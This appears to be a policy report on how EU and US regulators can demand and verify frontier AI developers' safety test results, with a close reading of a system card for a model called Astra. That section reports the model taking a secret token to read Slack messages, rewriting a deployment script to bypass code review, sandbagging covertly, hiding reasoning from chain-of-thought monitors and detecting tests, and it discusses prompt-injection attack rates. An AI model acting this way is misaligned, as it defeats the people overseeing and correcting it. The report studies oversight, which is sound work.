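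The Code lists filters, refusal training and limits on who may use a model as examples of safety mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It also calls for signatories to monitor a model after release. They may choose their own methods, and the Code's examples include bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs and checks on hidden chains of thought. The parts on testing and model behaviour don't require a separate figure for a classifier's false-alarm rate, or a log of the requests that a substitute model answered.

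### How officials could tell whether a report is accurate

The Code has an unusual safeguard against selective reporting. For each relevant evaluation, signatories must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, or a "sufficiently large" number if the Office asks.

Five samples can show an official what a test looked like, but they are unlikely to expose occasional errors. If a developer has wrongly scored 1% of the transcripts in a large evaluation, the chance that five random transcripts include an error is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. A 95% chance would require about 300 transcripts. The official also relies on the developer to draw the sample honestly, unless the Office receives the full list of transcripts and picks from it.

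Signatories must also normally have qualified independent evaluators test each new model. Kodama and Chen report a recommendation that these evaluators get at least 20 business days of access before release. The Model Report must describe the access and resources the evaluators had, or the evaluators can give this information to the Office directly, which makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate how thorough the testing was.

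After release, signatories must also offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chain of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A developer's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would, for instance, materially increase the risk.

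A developer can avoid these requirements for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This exception prevents needless repeat assessments when a company releases a slightly smaller version of an old model. But the developer first judges whether a model qualifies, and an official who doubts that judgement will need the evidence behind it.

### What the AI Office can demand

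The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The firm adds that the Omnibus, the package of amendments that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, did not change these enforcement powers.

The main tool is the request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make a request.

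An official who doubts a filter could ask for every version of the classifier's rules since launch, the measured error rates, and the dates on which the thresholds changed. A developer would probably answer a general request for "information about safeguards" with promotional material.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Office evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Office must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, through an API or other technical means, or to its source code. The article doesn't mention helpful-only versions, though "further appropriate technical means and tools" could include them. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal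 testing and safeguards.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently refuses a request, denies access to a model, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

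The Act's fine for misleading information appears in the same clause as its fine for failing to answer an Article 91 request, so it may not cover a misleading Model Report. Such a report might still break another of the Act's rules, but the Commission would have to show which one. It could avoid most of that argument by formally requesting the same information, even when the Office already has the developer's account.

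The Commission calls its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the "first tool of choice", and plans to use formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Dialogue is quicker, and engineers may speak more openly when lawyers haven't drafted every answer. But a developer can be vague in a meeting at less legal risk than in reply to a formal request, and outsiders can't see whether the Office accepted a poor answer.

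#### Trade secrets

A developer can't refuse to answer just because the material is commercially sensitive. Articles 53 and 55 place the information authorities obtain, "including trade secrets", under the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Those rules require officials to protect business secrets and source code, and to request only what they strictly need.

Article 53 expressly preserves developers' need to protect trade secrets when they give information to businesses that build products on their models. Its clause on documents for the AI Office has no such reservation. The drafters evidently meant officials to see more than customers do, as Kolt and colleagues recommend.

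Developers can still use secrecy to slow regulators down. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcement despite Article 78. A company might dispute whether the Office needs a classifier's training examples, or offer to show them only on its own premises. The product stays on sale during these disputes.

Because of the confidentiality rules, the public also learns little of what the Office receives. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce risks, and it exempts similarly safe models.

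### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Lawyers can read the Act in two ways on whether it covers models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On the narrow reading, a pre-release snapshot that a red team is testing falls outside the Act, and the developer has no obligations to the Office for it.

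The broad reading starts from the Act's other provisions. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Article 53 requires documentation of the testing process, most of which takes place before release. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. Developers could hardly meet these duties if the Act covered nothing that happened before release.

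For a model that does reach the market, the narrow reading mainly affects when the Office can demand test results. It may prevent the Office from demanding them while the tests are still running, but it doesn't plausibly let a developer leave them out of the file afterwards, since the file has to describe them. An official could therefore ask how Anthropic tested the earlier snapshot of Fable 5, even though it never sold that snapshot.

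A model that the developer uses only internally is a harder case. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Act probably covers most such use. They start from Article 3(11), under which a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use. Recital 97 adds that a developer who builds a model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Since staff normally use a model together with tools and internal software, most operational use would qualify.

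The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exception doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a frontier developer couldn't rely on it for its most capable model.

Two weaknesses remain. First, a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a duty on its own, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries are untested. Second, the Act regulates the EU market, so if engineers in California use a model on American servers and no European office has access, the company can argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

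Kwon and Casper say that for internal systems the Office will mainly receive the general Framework, because the Code requires a Model Report only when a developer places a model on the market. But if Recital 97 treats internal use as placement on the market, the developer should owe a Model Report as well. A developer that wants to disclose less will argue that internal use isn't placement on the market, and the Office can't rely on receiving the report until the Commission or a court rejects that argument.

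### The United States: from a duty to an invitation

For about 15 months, the federal government required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their red-team tests and what they had done to improve those results. Developers also had to report their training activities and how they protected the model weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national security.

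In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter and require companies to answer its follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had completed the rule, and the quarterly collection never began.

The federal measures of 2026 depend on the companies' cooperation. An order in June provided for voluntary testing. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. In October a federal statement described incident reporting as a duty but gave no mechanism for it, so developers would have to work out for themselves what to report and would face no obvious penalty for reporting nothing.

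The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a stronger proposal introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights on request. With the weights, officials could run their own tests without relying on a company's interface, but holding them would also make the department a bigger target for thieves.

### California

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Because the law applies from the start of training, it avoids part of the European argument about release. Stricter rules cover "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

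Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, work with third parties and secure their models. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework is binding. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published promises, failing to publish a required document or making a prohibited false statement about its risks.

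Holding companies to their own frameworks makes specific promises legally riskier than vague ones. A company that promises 500 hours of expert red-teaming can break the law by stopping at 400, but it could legally stop much earlier if it had promised only "appropriate testing", so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. California requires the framework to address a list of topics, which limits how empty it can be, but the incentive to be vague remains.

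The law also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute does not require them to send that text to the state routinely, so California's officials may at first see only the redacted version that the public sees. The AI Office, by contrast, receives an unredacted Framework.

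Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the state about. Kwon and Casper stress that this is only a summary. The state doesn't receive the evaluation data or the logs, and the law provides no independent way to check the summary's accuracy. They also note that developers must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but that the law doesn't define "extensively".

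#### Incidents are a poor substitute for test results

California requires developers to report most critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also requires the final report to include a root cause analysis.

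But a red team can find a dangerous weakness without causing an incident. California's definition of an incident covers deaths and injuries from loss of control, catastrophic risks that materialise, and stolen weights that lead to someone being hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but excludes such behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise developers would have to report successful experiments as emergencies. Under this definition, however, a developer could find a jailbreak and leave it open for six months, and California may receive no report until someone uses it.

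Employees can fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risks if they tell the state's Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. California's general labour law protects other employees who report a suspected breach of SB 53. Staff whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026. A whistleblower can reveal that a summary is false, but must first recognise the problem and decide to risk their career.

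### New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. Its main addition is a register of developers. It also shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detailed frameworks. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions equivalent to California's. The Act's quarterly summaries of internal use are as hard to verify as those under SB 53.

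Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. The law's value to regulators will depend heavily on which records auditors can see and who receives their full findings. With access to a company's test logs, auditors could check its summary against them, which officials in California and New York have no routine way to do. If auditors see only policies and minutes, they would learn whether the company followed its procedure but little about whether the safeguards worked.

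The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier AI. Existing regulators can ask questions within their own fields. For example, the data protection authority can investigate how a company handles personal information. No official has a specific power to demand a developer's jailbreak results or its assessment of biological risks. A developer that withdrew from its testing agreement with AISI would not break any frontier AI law.

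### When safeguards change

All these laws are hard to apply to a product that its developer can change in an afternoon. The EU Code requires signatories to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for release has been "materially undermined". Giving the model more tools or computing power can meet this test. California and New York let developers describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

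In each case the developer is the first to decide what counts as material. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change seemed large enough to report. The quarterly summary would come later and contain little detail about how the system had developed.

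The same problem affects safeguards on public products. Suppose a developer loosens a classifier's threshold five times, each time letting through another 2% of the harmful requests that reach it. The developer could consider each change minor, though together they add ten percentage points. A rule based on comparing current safeguards with those in the last report would catch this increase, which a rule applied to each change separately might never catch.

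### Knowing enough to ask

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in the regulation of internal systems. An authority normally establishes that a company or activity falls under the law, demands information, judges whether the company has complied, and then enforces the rules. To take the first step, it may need to know how much computing went into a model, what the model can do and whether staff already use it. Often only the developer has those facts, and the authority can't compel the developer to disclose them until it has established that the law applies.

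The federal bill, for example, would require covered developers to hand over code and weights on request, including for unreleased models. But the Energy Department would first have to learn that a developer was covered. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not help, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable system internally for years, in breach of its duty to participate, without doing anything that alerted the department.

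New York requires large developers to file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Officials will know from this register whom to ask, but they still won't know which systems each company runs internally or how capable those systems are. California has no comparable register.

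This circularity is less of a problem for the best-known companies. Regulators don't need a register to know that OpenAI trains frontier models, and the construction of a huge data centre is hard to hide. Once a company has a model on the European market, the AI Office can also request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, so it could ask whether the company uses a more capable model internally.

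The company might reply that Article 91 concerns the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and that an unreleased model is a different model, which the Act does not cover. To fine the company for refusing, the Commission would have to show that the Act did cover it. For that, it would need to know how and where staff used the model, which is the information it had requested. The circularity can therefore also arise with a well-known company, if outsiders do not know about the model.

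Legislators could base a disclosure duty on facts that officials can observe without the developer's help. California already uses annual revenue to decide who is a large developer. A law could require any AI company above a certain revenue to list all models it has trained beyond a computing threshold, including unreleased ones. The list would not need to include trade secrets, and a false entry would be an offence that investigators could prove from computing bills. A revenue test alone would miss small companies with powerful models, so the law would need another trigger for them, such as large purchases of computing time.

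### Who reads the answers

In May 2024, the Commission presented a structure for the AI Office with more than 140 planned staff in five units, which covered AI safety, regulation and compliance, research, innovation policy and the use of AI for public benefit. Because that total included economists, lawyers and administrators as well as people who could judge a jailbreak test, it is only an upper limit on the number available to read Model Reports.

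If a Model Report covers 20 evaluations and includes the minimum five transcripts from each, an official who spends half an hour on each transcript needs 50 hours to read them all. Reading 300 transcripts from each evaluation, enough for a good chance of catching an error that occurs in 1% of them, would take the Office 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work, for a single model. Software can sort the transcripts and flag suspicious ones, but somebody has to check the software, and half an hour is probably too short for a record like that of Astra's 29-hour attempt to attack a browser.

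The Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Contractors and the independent experts allowed under Article 92 can run tests and examine code, but officials still have to choose the questions and decide whether an answer justifies a fine.

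The Office's responsibilities may also grow faster than its staff. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to give the Office central oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The same specialists would have to handle this work alongside their existing tasks. A developer that sends a complete and honest Model Report could then wait months for a serious question about it, by which time the classifier described in the report may have changed.

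## What developers publish about their tests and safeguards

People who can't send a developer a formal request have to rely on what it publishes. To measure how much companies publish, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public documents of 13 companies on the same 100 questions. The average score was about 41. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

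Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

### How the researchers scored the companies

Each of the 100 questions, or indicators, is worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. A company earns one point for naming the parties it contracted to evaluate risks, and another for publishing the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

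Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports answering the questions. The team used public sources to write reports for six more, including Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its staff were too busy.

Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft score. Each company clarified or corrected about 19 answers on average, and the average score rose by nearly ten points, almost a quarter of its final value. Without those responses, a careful outsider would have underestimated what some companies were willing to make public.

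Some of the information was already public but hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, the team also ran a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each company, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed material they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything.

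### Results on risks and safeguards

The total score is a poor guide to how much a company reveals about safety. Only ten of the 100 indicators cover risk evaluation and the mitigations built into a model, and each counts for as much as the question about water use. IBM earned its 95 for a model that cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic matched it on model mitigations, with four points out of five. The individual indicators are more useful here:

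| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| The mitigations it added in post-training | 8 |
| Evidence of how well those mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the tests of mitigations | 0 |

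Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the first row and the third has commercial causes, since good capability scores help sell a model and published risks can help someone sue the developer. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that their mitigations worked, and none of them gave enough detail for others to repeat those tests.

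Companies averaged 43% on monitoring after release. OpenAI earned five of the seven points, Anthropic four, Google three and Meta two, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney earned none. The seven indicators cover measures such as bug bounties, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers, but not how often a classifier misses a harmful request or blocks a harmless one. A company could therefore earn full marks without revealing either figure.

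The scores are also for an earlier generation of models. The companies' flagships as of May 2025 included Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which all came out well before Fable 5 and Astra.

### Why the fall from 58 is hard to interpret

The average in the 2024 edition was 58. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, describes the drop as a decline in openness and notes that the criteria changed. Those changes make the two averages much harder to compare. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team altered, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for.

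The Index also covered a different set of companies in 2025. Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14) were scored for the first time. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies from 2024 had also dropped out, so the 2024 average of 58 and the adjusted 2025 average are still based on different groups.

Companies also put in less effort. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so part of the fall in scores may reflect unwillingness to fill in a long questionnaire, which is a fairly mild form of secrecy.

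Some of the decline is still real. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing and energy figures it had given in 2024. A like-for-like comparison would have to use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies scored in both years, which leaves 81 answers. Few of those would concern red-teaming or filters.

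### Promises, disclosures and facts

METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety policies instead measures what the companies have promised. Nine of the twelve policies set out when or how often the company will test its models, but only seven commit it to drawing out a model's full capabilities during the tests. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. A company can make all of these commitments without publishing any test results, and it can also publish many results that it never promised.

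The two studies, published in the same month, reach different conclusions about xAI. METR lists it among the companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, while Wan and colleagues say it discloses no risk thresholds. The teams may have used different versions of xAI's documents, or the Index may have required more detail to award a point. Either way, a regulator shouldn't treat a tick in one of these tables as conclusive.

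Neither study tests whether the companies' statements are true, which matters because published results can be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing its card for Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A scorer who read the card before the revision would have counted the results as disclosed and had no reason to deduct points for the error.

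Document studies also can't show what a regulator has received in confidence. According to the Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, signatories must provide their model documentation to the AI Office and to businesses that build on the model, but not to the public. xAI's public documents scored 14, but the company has signed the Code's safety chapter, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office knows a good deal about it or very little.

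### A close reading of the Astra card

A system card contains much more detail than a scorecard can show. The table below covers the chapters on robustness, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's card.

| Item | What OpenAI reports | What those chapters leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Gray Swan, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, each with its subject | How many people worked on each test |
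| Time | Three days for Apollo; a "limited amount" for AISI's monitoring tests | How many days AISI had |
| Version | "Near-final" for Apollo; a checkpoint with safeguards for Gray Swan | How these differed from the released model |
| Safeguards | Off for the main jailbreak and alignment tests; on for tests of protections for under-18s | How the full product would handle the same jailbreaks |
| Failures | 34 serious flags in simulated office use, with four cases described | What happened in the other 30 |
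| Fixes and retests | Repeat tests with jailbreaks from earlier rounds | What OpenAI changed after each of the four cases |
| Filter errors | How often monitors missed misbehaviour that OpenAI had ordered | How often they err in ordinary use |

This is a lot of information by the standards of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. OpenAI describes the four cases plainly. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment script to get around a rule that only reviewed code could go live. A regulator could ask a precise question about either case, which would be impossible if the card gave only a total.

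Readers still have to check which configuration produced each result. OpenAI runs many tests without the surrounding safeguards to see how the model behaves by itself. These results can help engineers decide what to retrain, but they don't measure what a customer could get out of the product. OpenAI also uses deliberately hard prompts and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 also mixes results from versions with and without safeguards.

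The choice of measure can change how robust a model appears as much as the configuration does. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or file try to hijack the model, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, averaged across the harmful behaviours it tested. The figures can both be right because OpenAI averaged over single queries, whereas Gray Swan gave the attacker repeated tries with different material.

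People who summarise the card can also leave out its caveats. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra did not attempt to go beyond its authorised scope in testing. That statement matches the results of one test, in which OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target beside very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But in another test in the card, Astra tried to get round a warning or access barrier in 19% of runs, against 64% for the older model. AISI's simulations also produced attacks outside the permitted scope. OpenAI cautions that Astra's rate of zero on the planted target is limited evidence about other tasks.

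Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but believes they are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. It cited the short testing period and how often Astra stated in its reasoning that it was being tested (41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest). OpenAI published this judgement along with the favourable figures, which would have looked like an endorsement on their own.

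### Reduced monitorability

The card's least flattering findings concern OpenAI's ability to supervise Astra by reading its chain of thought. A monitor can catch a model planning something forbidden this way only if the plan appears in the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra writes a shorter and less informative chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much better at controlling what it includes.

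To measure this control, OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction on how to write their notes, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. Among notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told the models not to think about the question. Astra filled its notes with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

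OpenAI also told the models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, this lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI added an instruction to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the notes caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the company's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model on this test. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

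Other results are more reassuring. OpenAI had ordered most of the misbehaviour, so these tests show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. Monitors with access to its actions caught every attack on the planted target, including some that came with no notes. OpenAI also told Astra to solve long mathematical problems in secret while it wrote software. A monitor with the full record always detected this, so Astra apparently can't yet hide a long chain of reasoning inside innocent text.

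OpenAI released Astra anyway. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by the company's staff, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73.

The alignment evidence depends partly on the monitoring. OpenAI's monitor judged misconduct in the simulation by reading the chain of thought, which the company also used to check whether Astra suspected a test. Astra showed suspicion in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This reduces the concern but can't rule out suspicions that Astra didn't write down, and the card's results make unwritten thoughts harder to dismiss than they were for earlier models. Better alignment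 is a plausible explanation for a gap that large on identical tasks, though its true size is uncertain.

OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It doesn't put a number on the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a future model had exceeded it. Still, the company published results that make its product look harder to supervise. A competitor that never ran these tests would have no such results to report, so its card might look better.

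### How to count a refusal

Some seemingly routine calculations in a system card depend on which mistake the developer would rather make. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks to test for a dangerous skill, and the model solves 40, fails 30 and refuses 30.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| As missing answers | 40 ÷ 70 | 57% |
| As successes | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |

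The same model behaviour can fall above or below the developer's threshold for extra safeguards, depending on the method. If the threshold is 50%, the model is below it under the first method and above it under the other two. If the threshold is 60%, the model is above it only under the last method.

Counting refusals as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done any of the tasks it refused, which is implausible for a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Leaving the refused tasks out assumes that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the others, which could be wrong in either direction because they may be harder or easier than the rest. Counting them as successes assumes that the model could have done them all, which probably overstates its ability but gives an upper limit on what it could have scored without refusing.

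OpenAI chose the upper limit for Astra's biological tests and also published the unadjusted scores. This is defensible because underrating the model could do much more harm than overrating it. Some biologists would face unnecessary safeguards if OpenAI overrated the model, but if it underrated the model, it may release a system that can help someone make a weapon. The model's refusals would offer little protection once an attacker found a jailbreak.

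The choice had a limited effect on the results. On the 60-question laboratory test described earlier, the scores of 63.33% and 90% correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and six wrong ones. Leaving out the 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the 80% threshold. Astra would have fallen below the threshold only if those 16 were counted as failures. On a virology test, Astra scored 55.78% before the adjustment and 63.11% after, both well above the 31% threshold. On a test of repairing laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36% before and 45.37% after, both below the 54% threshold.

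The method can mislead when people compare models that refuse at different rates. If an older model solved 40 of the 100 tasks, failed 50 and refused ten, its adjusted score would be 50%. The newer model above solves no more tasks but refuses 20 that the older one failed, so its score is 70%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect and attributes Astra's very large jumps on some tests mostly to safety training. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches much the same conclusion.

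The upper limit also accounts only for open refusals. If ten of the model's 30 failures were deliberate wrong answers, its real ability could be as high as 80%, and no method of counting refusals would reveal it. Nothing in the card suggests that Astra deliberately answered wrongly in the biological tests, but the sandbagging results mean that OpenAI can't rule this out just by reading the model's notes. Testing a version trained not to refuse would largely solve the problem of how to count refusals, but it wouldn't solve the problem of deliberate wrong answers.

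### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, uses OpenAI's treatment of refusals to argue for a new kind of disclosure. She accepts that this treatment is defensible and was partly disclosed. But she objects that the card doesn't identify it as a choice about which error to prefer, so readers may mistake it for a technical necessity and never think to challenge it.

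Her second example is the decision to release Astra despite its reduced monitorability. She argues that more evaluators wouldn't settle that, because they would still be grading against the developer's own standards. Her third is Anthropic's decision not to give AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, days before Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. She thinks oversight shouldn't depend on developers acting in good faith, though they may have done so in both cases.

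Under her proposal, the AI Office would keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. It could follow the stages already in the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would state what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office could then compare companies and ask why one always differs from the rest, but it wouldn't tell them what to decide.

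An entry on refusals might read: "We counted refusals as successes because we would rather overestimate this risk. The score is 90% by this method, 86% if refusals are excluded and 63% if they count as failures." The developer already has these numbers, so the entry would take little time to write, and it would give nothing useful to an attacker.

One objection to the taxonomy is that people could evidently find these choices without it, since all three of Martino Lena's examples come from public documents. It would add more at companies that publish less, where a blank entry would at least show officials what to ask about. For OpenAI, it would mainly save readers from searching a very long system card.

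Value judgements are also hard to separate from technical ones. How cautious to be about biological weapons depends on values, but whether a model could have solved the tasks it refused is a factual question, which an experiment with a version that doesn't refuse could largely answer. A developer might use the list to present the whole matter as a difference of principle and skip the experiment. The Office could guard against this by asking what evidence would change the developer's mind.

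Companies might fill the list with phrases such as "we took a cautious approach", which nobody can compare. Requiring companies to report the result under each reasonable alternative, as in the entry above, would make that harder wherever the choice affects a number. It would work less well for a decision like releasing Astra, where there is no second score to report. For that decision, the Office could ask OpenAI to quantify the limit it mentions.

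Publicity could also have an unwelcome effect. If every company can see that its competitors leave refusals out, the one that counts them as successes will look more dangerous and may switch to the common method. The Office's figures would then be consistent but less cautious. The Office could reduce the pressure to switch by publishing all the results side by side, so that no company gained from its choice of headline number.

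The list would also need constant revision, because officials can include only the choices they know about, and developers invent new tests faster than regulators revise codes. Martino Lena wants to put the list into the next version of the Code, but it would then not cover companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, unless the Office requested the same information from them. An entry can also be wrong, as when a developer says that it counted every refusal as a success but its software missed some. An official would need the transcripts, or the model itself, to find out.

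## What outsiders can learn by testing the public product

Anyone with an account can check some of a developer's claims by sending the model requests and reading the answers. A regulator that does only this has black-box access. It can prove that a safeguard failed on a particular request, but it gets much weaker evidence that the safeguards work in general, and almost none about how the developer built them.

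### Three systems that look the same from outside

Suppose an official sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a product and receives 20 harmful answers. At least three very different systems could have produced that result.

| System | Share the model refuses | Share of the rest the filter stops | Harmful answers with the filter | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | No filter | 20 | 20 |
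| B | 80% | 90% | 20 | 200 |
| C | 60% | 95% | 20 | 400 |

In system B, the model refuses 800 requests and writes harmful answers to the other 200, of which the filter stops 180. In system C, the model refuses 600 requests and writes harmful answers to the other 400, of which the filter stops 380. The calculation assumes that the filter checks finished answers, that an answer is harmful whenever the model doesn't refuse, and that removing the filter would not change how the model behaves. It also assumes that the user sees the same message whichever layer stopped the answer.

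Sending more requests would not help the official tell these systems apart. If the model refuses a share *r* of requests and the filter stops a share *f* of the rest, the share of requests that get harmful answers is (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*). The official knows that this is about 0.02, but can't work out *r* and *f* from it, only that neither is above 98%. Without the filter, the model could give anywhere between 20 and 1,000 harmful answers.

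The difference matters whenever the filter is weaker or missing. A thief who stole the weights would have the model without the filter. If the developer of system C loosened its filter so that it stopped 90% of harmful answers instead of 95%, the number getting through would double to 40. This couldn't happen with system A, which has no filter. But a new weakness in system A would usually take longer to fix, because its developer would have to retrain the model rather than change a filter.

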